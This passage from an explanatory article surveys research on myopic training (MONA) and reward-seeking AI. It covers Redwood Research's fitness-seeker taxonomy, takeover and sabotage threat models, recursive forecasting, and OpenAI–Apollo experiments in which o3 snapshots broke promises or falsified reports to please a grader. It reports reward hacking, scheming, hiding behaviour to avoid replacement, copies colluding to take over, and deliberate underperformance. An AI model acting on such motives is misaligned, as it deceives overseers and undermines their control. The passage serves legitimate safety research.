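| Blocked the camera and scored twice | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Behaved as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

The first two columns come from the released data, and only the third comes from new training.

The learned overseer consisted of two simple classifiers. One estimated the probability that an action would lead to the intended behavior, and the other the probability that it would lead to the trick. The approval was the first estimate minus the second.

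An agent trained with this approval never used the trick of blocking the camera and scoring twice, but it failed to do the task in most episodes. Heath acknowledged that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack its reward. Training lasted only 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. Longer training might have produced a competent agent or brought the trick back. The learned overseer taught the agent little in the time available, and the result is almost no evidence about whether the overseer would be safe.

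The test is also limited because training the overseer's second classifier requires labeled examples of the trick. A program can easily label them on a small grid by counting the boxes in the hole. But MONA's main attraction was that it could work when nobody can recognize the bad behavior, and an overseer trained on labeled examples of that behavior doesn't test this.

### Longer tasks

Few published studies build directly on MONA, and Heath's uses only the grid environment. Meanwhile, researchers working on language-model agents have put much effort into scoring individual steps, but usually for a different purpose. They want to give agents more frequent feedback, because a single reward at the end of a long task gives an agent little to learn from. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, nearly all the step-scoring methods it covers try to provide this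 feedback without asking people to label steps.

That goal makes it tempting to score steps by their later results, such as how often the task succeeds afterward. Farquhar and colleagues had specifically excluded such scores from MONA because they reward a step that sets up a trick as readily as one that makes real progress.

Research on reward hacking has often focused on shorter interactions. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes a different remedy, constraining how training can change a model, but leaves multi-turn tasks to future work. It suggests that reward hacking may be more pronounced in those tasks because an agent can exploit its reward through a sequence of actions. MONA's own language-model experiments used two-step tasks.

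## 2026: AI systems that seek reward only for the present task

MONA removes a training incentive to plan ahead, but it doesn't determine the trained model's goals. In 2026, researchers at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, examined in detail the possibility that a model might learn to pursue the score itself if much of its training consists of automatically scored tasks. If the model pursues only the score for its present task, it is myopic in roughly the way Hubinger had hoped to verify, but it has the wrong goal, which no developer chose.

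In *Fitness-Seekers*, published in January 2026, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research described a family of such models. A fitness-seeker seeks reward, reinforcement or selection for its own sake. A schemer, like the deceptive robot on the three-by-three grid, seeks reward only to protect a long-term goal, so it must repeatedly reason that reward serves that goal. Since this reasoning never improves its score, Mallen thought training might gradually remove it and leave a model that seeks only the reward.

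### Episode, action or deployment

A reward-on-the-episode seeker tries to get a high reward for the current episode. A return-on-the-action seeker tries only to increase the number that training uses to reinforce its current action. In basic policy-gradient training, that number is the return, the discounted sum of rewards from the action onward.

A deployment-influence seeker tries to get its own way of thinking used after release, even if that means receiving less reward.

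Language models usually get a single reward at the end of a task, and every action then has that reward as its return. Wanting reward for the episode and wanting return on the action therefore lead to the same behavior. They can differ when rewards arrive at several steps. Suppose the discount factor is 0.5 and a model's first action commits it to one of two plans:

| Plan | Rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 | Total reward | Return on the first action |
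|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 0, 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 0, 0, 10 | 10 | 2.5 |

A model that seeks the highest total reward for the episode chooses plan B, while a return-on-the-action seeker chooses plan A. Mallen used "reward on the episode" only for a single final reward, so applying the term to a total extends its meaning.

### Why a narrow concern might make takeover harder

A reward-on-the-episode seeker could get the highest possible reward by taking control of the system that assigns it. To do this by overpowering people, it would need enough actions within one episode, or help from instances in other episodes, which would gain nothing from its reward. A return-on-the-action seeker is more limited, because even the other actions in its own episode are chosen for different aims. Mallen thought a takeover using one action would be nearly impossible.

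An AI that is selfish at each action could still cooperate across actions to take over. Each action that contributes risks detection, and if a successful takeover would benefit every action, the AI has a reason each time to leave the risk to the others. Once it gains control, the AI also has no selfish reason to reward the actions that helped, just as the traveler in Parfit's hitchhiker has no selfish reason to pay the driver after reaching town. But by then rewarding them would take almost none of its resources, so even a slight regard for its other actions would be enough. Mallen therefore did not find these obstacles very reassuring.

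The protection also depends on how long an episode lasts. One conversation contains two episodes if developers reward a model separately for doing a task and for confessing afterwards to any cheating, and many conversations form a single episode if they share a reward. A model that gets its reward after building one training environment probably doesn't have time to overpower anyone, but a model that treats its whole deployment as one episode might have enough. Developers could encourage this by continuing to train the model in deployment and scoring each action by its estimated contribution to the success of the whole project.

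Mallen suggested using MONA to produce return-on-the-action seekers deliberately. Suppose an agent writes tests and then a program. Careful tests receive an approval of 1 and lead to a program that receives a reward of 0.7. Easy tests receive an approval of 0.8 and lead to a program that receives a reward of 1. A model that maximizes the total writes easy tests, for 1.8 rather than 1.7. MONA reinforces the choice of tests based only on the approval they receive, so it favors a model that writes careful ones.

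After training, developers would tell the model that every action now receives the final reward for the task, with no separate approval. The model would then choose each action to earn that reward, making it as useful as a reward-on-the-episode seeker. It would also regain the incentive to write easy tests, so the hope is to lower the risk of takeover, not to reduce reward hacking. Mallen cautioned that MONA might produce a mix of other motives instead.

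Deployment-influence seekers offer much less protection. They hide whatever might lead developers to replace them, and Mallen thought they would be at fairly high risk of eventually taking over. Developers who notice a reward-seeker and train against its visible misbehavior could also create a deployment-influence seeker by accident, because they may be selecting for a model that seeks to survive selection.

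### Goals beyond the episode

Carlsmith's *Two sources of beyond-episode goals* (2023) defines a beyond-episode goal as one that reaches past the period that training directly pressures a model to care about. *Two concepts of an episode*, another section of the same report, gives the example of a company that rewards a model now for actions that seem likely to raise long-run profit. The model might come to want long-run profit itself, and might even score best by doing so. Carlsmith still counts this as a beyond-episode goal, because training responds directly only to what happens within the episode. MONA's approval rewards actions in the same way, so it could also encourage beyond-episode goals.

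A model that seeks only reward could still be far-sighted if it seeks reward for every copy of itself. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (Woodruff and Mallen, 2026) gave a reason to expect this. Text about AI usually treats a model as one individual with one name, and developers often train it to have a consistent character, so it may think of all its copies as itself before it learns to seek reward.

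Training can correct a model's concern for reward beyond the present episode only where episodes affect one another. For example, a model that wants reward for all its copies might refuse to confess to a trick, so that developers don't stop other copies from using it. It would then miss the reward for confessing. If episodes are isolated, a model that cares about later ones may score just as well as one that doesn't, as Hubinger had pointed out about the button.

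The model might also learn to hide its wider concern until training ends. For reward-seekers in the near future, Woodruff and Mallen's tentative personal estimates are 55% for an on-episode reward-seeker, 25% for a beyond-episode one that protects its goal, and 20% for a beyond-episode one that doesn't. Though they take the myopic case seriously, they consider it only slightly more likely than not.

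### Rewards from the future

A model that seeks only the reward for its present task may still be influenced by the prospect of someone changing that reward years later. Mallen raised this problem in the February 2026 post *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?*, arguing that whoever ends up in power could reward past AI systems for having helped and would need few resources to do so. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026) restates the basic argument.

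Suppose honest work earns a reward of 1, and a model thinks there is a 0.1% chance that a future AI will take over and raise the reward for today's sabotage to 5,000. Sabotage then has an expected reward of 5, so the model prefers it to honest work. This is true even if the model cares only about the reward for its present task, as long as it doesn't matter to the model when that reward arrives.

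A model that ignores everything after next week would not respond to that offer. But however short its horizon, it might respond if it thought a future AI was simulating it and would reward it immediately, as in Carlsmith's speculation.

Mallen considered this plausible but quite uncertain. Acting on such beliefs in training would usually lower a model's score, so training might remove them, though perhaps not if they rarely affected its behavior. One proposed remedy is to train several copies in situations that look identical, with reward functions written by different people. The developers would deploy only the copy whose reward they wrote, hoping it would respond only to their incentives.

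### How selfish models could still cause a catastrophe

*Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* also describes dangers that don't depend on the distant future. It often takes few resources to satisfy fitness-seekers, so developers might give them most of what they want as long as they appear to cooperate. But other people or AI systems could make similar offers. One copy of a model with an ambitious goal might promise reward to many selfish copies in return for help, and the promise would be credible once a takeover looked feasible.

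A myopic motive may also not last. A model that has always sought reward may find strong evidence in deployment that it is no longer being rewarded, and may then reconsider what it wants. If even one copy adopts a long-term goal, it has a reason to spread that goal to other copies through shared notes or memory, while a copy that wants only its current reward has little reason to protect that motive or pass it on. Mallen presented this as speculation, but it adds a specific mechanism to the 2021 worry that long-term values would eventually prevail.

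Mallen's other concern was work that only looks good. A fitness-seeker tries to do well only in ways that someone might check. Researchers can run a benchmark to test whether a change makes a model more capable, but it is harder to check whether a safety plan is sound. AI systems might therefore speed up capability research more than safety research, while the safety work looks excellent. This danger has the most evidence, since models already write expected test answers into their programs and play down problems in their work. But Mallen noted that a model might also do poor work on tasks that are hard to check because training never taught it to do better.

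If fitness-seekers become capable enough, taking control may be the most reliable way to get even a reward that developers could easily provide. Mallen therefore thought their limited ambitions would give developers more time but would not keep much more capable systems safe.

### Recursive forecasting

A model that wants only near-term rewards is also a poor source of long-range advice. In *Recursive forecasting* (April 2026), Arun Jose developed a possible solution, mostly from Mallen's ideas. Jose imagines an AI called Requiem in August 2032. Its forecasts are excellent up to a month ahead, but its forecast of November's presidential election is polished and inaccurate. In training, developers could check only its short-range forecasts against what happened. They rated its long-range forecasts immediately, so Requiem learned to make those look good.

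Jose suggested replacing the long-range forecast with a chain of shorter ones:

| Date | What developers ask Requiem to predict | What they compare the answer with |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | The answer it will give in September | The September answer |
| September 7 | The answer it will give in October | The October answer |
| October 7 | The winner | The election result |

Suppose developers ask Requiem each month for a candidate's chance of winning in November and penalize the squared error. In October, Requiem does best by giving its true estimate. In September, it might expect new polls to move that estimate to 80% or 40%, with equal probability. Its best answer is then the average, 60%, which is also its honest estimate in September. The same reasoning applies in August, so each forecast is an honest estimate of the candidate's chance in November, even though Requiem optimizes only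 for the next month.

A shared bias can build up along the chain. If the honest forecast is always 60% but Requiem adds two percentage points each time, it will say 62% in October, 64% in September and 66% in August. Training would penalize these errors. A larger problem is that the method requires Requiem to believe the developers will score it as promised. The method would also not help if Requiem's forecasts were poor for some other reason, such as a habit of flattering users.

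Every forecast in the chain depends on the final comparison with reality. If the question is whether AI systems will take over, Requiem may predict that those systems will control its reward afterwards. Its last forecast before a takeover would then be whatever they would reward, and it would try to make each earlier forecast match the next one. Jose therefore recommended the method mainly for questions that developers can settle well before any takeover. Even then, a model could exploit a flawed measurement. For example, if developers ask which safety test will work best, it might name the one that will do best on their benchmark, even if that test misses real problems.

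The method also fails when a forecast changes the outcome. In Jose's example, several AI companies ask the model whether their rivals will keep to cautious release schedules. The model predicts that most will speed up. Each company reads this, decides that being the only cautious one is too risky, and speeds up too, so the prediction comes true largely because the model made it. Jose mentioned LCDT as a possible remedy, since an LCDT agent would ignore its influence on the companies' decisions. He noted, however, that LCDT has its own problems and would need changes to work here.

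One reader suggested asking about past events from after the model's training data ended. Developers could then score forecasts of any range immediately. This would work for training but would not give a model any incentive to be honest about a future that nobody can check yet.

### Offering a model its reward

Mallen proposed looking for reward-seekers with "honest tests". Developers would place a model in an isolated environment, truthfully tell it that it fully controls its weights and training there, and see whether it sets its own reward to the maximum. The model would know that doing so might keep developers from deploying it. Like Xu and Hubinger's button, the test lets the model gain now by accepting a loss later.

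A reward-on-the-episode seeker should take the offer. A refusal is harder to interpret, because an aligned model, a schemer and a deployment-influence seeker would all have reasons to refuse. So would a reward-seeker that doesn't believe the offer and expects developers to stop it before it gains anything. Developers might be more believable if they have a reputation for honesty, but training the model against its own test results may just teach it to distrust the next offer.

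Accepting the offer would be good evidence of misalignment but not of complete myopia. Mallen pointed out that a model that mostly seeks reward but also has a weak long-term goal would probably accept too. In deployment, the same model might quietly undermine its developers whenever it would lose little reward by doing so.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, tested whether models seek reward. The study changed what a model believed its grader (an automated process that scores its output) would reward, then measured whether the model's behavior followed.

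The researchers trained models on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents that presented the grader's preferences as facts. Stating the preferences in a prompt would have been unreliable, because the model might have disbelieved them or recognized a test. The documents never described how AI models responded to those preferences, so a model couldn't copy the behavior from them.

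Changing one belief would still leave the result ambiguous. If a model learns that the grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, it may write more of them because it assumes that users like them too. The researchers therefore trained two copies. One learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops, and the other learned the reverse. The measure is

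gap = R(grader prefers comprehensions) − R(grader prefers loops)

where R is how often the model uses comprehensions instead of loops. If the rates are 70% and 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that followed its users would have a negative gap. The researchers also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law.

To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a different target: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trying to please. In a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack, the average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

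The main experiments used snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models sided with the grader more often as training went on. When the documents set users, leadership and the law against one another, the gaps in how often the models sided with each changed much less, so the models had not just become more responsive to authority in general.

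The researchers then tested honesty by requiring a model to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. The documents stated either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished.

| Snapshot | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
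|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot broke its promise about as often before reading any of the documents as it did after reading in them that the grader rewarded finishing. Most of the gap therefore comes from the snapshot becoming more honest when it believed that honesty earned reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) also reports the pattern in a test where a model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports. These snapshots had no safety training, so the figures don't show how a released model would behave.

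The study provides good evidence that reward-seeking grew during this training run, but it doesn't measure myopia. A model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks it only to protect a long-term goal would both change their behavior when the grader's preferences changed. Højmark and colleagues deliberately counted both as reward-seekers.

The researchers later listed open problems, including how to tell whether a model seeks reward for its own sake or as a means to long-term goals. They suggested changing the model's beliefs about whether graders have any power over those goals. A model that values approval for its own sake should keep trying to please the grader either way, while a schemer should stop if it believes the grader can't affect its goals. The researchers thought reward-seeking in current models was probably the less worrying kind, with no further motive.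 They also asked whether reward-seeking makes a model harder to align, and whether safety training changes a model's values or only its beliefs about what graders want.

The method itself has other open problems. The invented documents might change a model in unintended ways, and more capable models might recognize the facts as false. Models also often failed to recall the new facts while working on difficult tasks, even when they could state them if asked. In one trial, the researchers tried to teach the model Kimi K2.5 that scoring too well on a benchmark would lead developers to remove some of its abilities. The model sometimes concluded that developers had already removed them, and underperformed because it believed it was no longer smart enough to do well.
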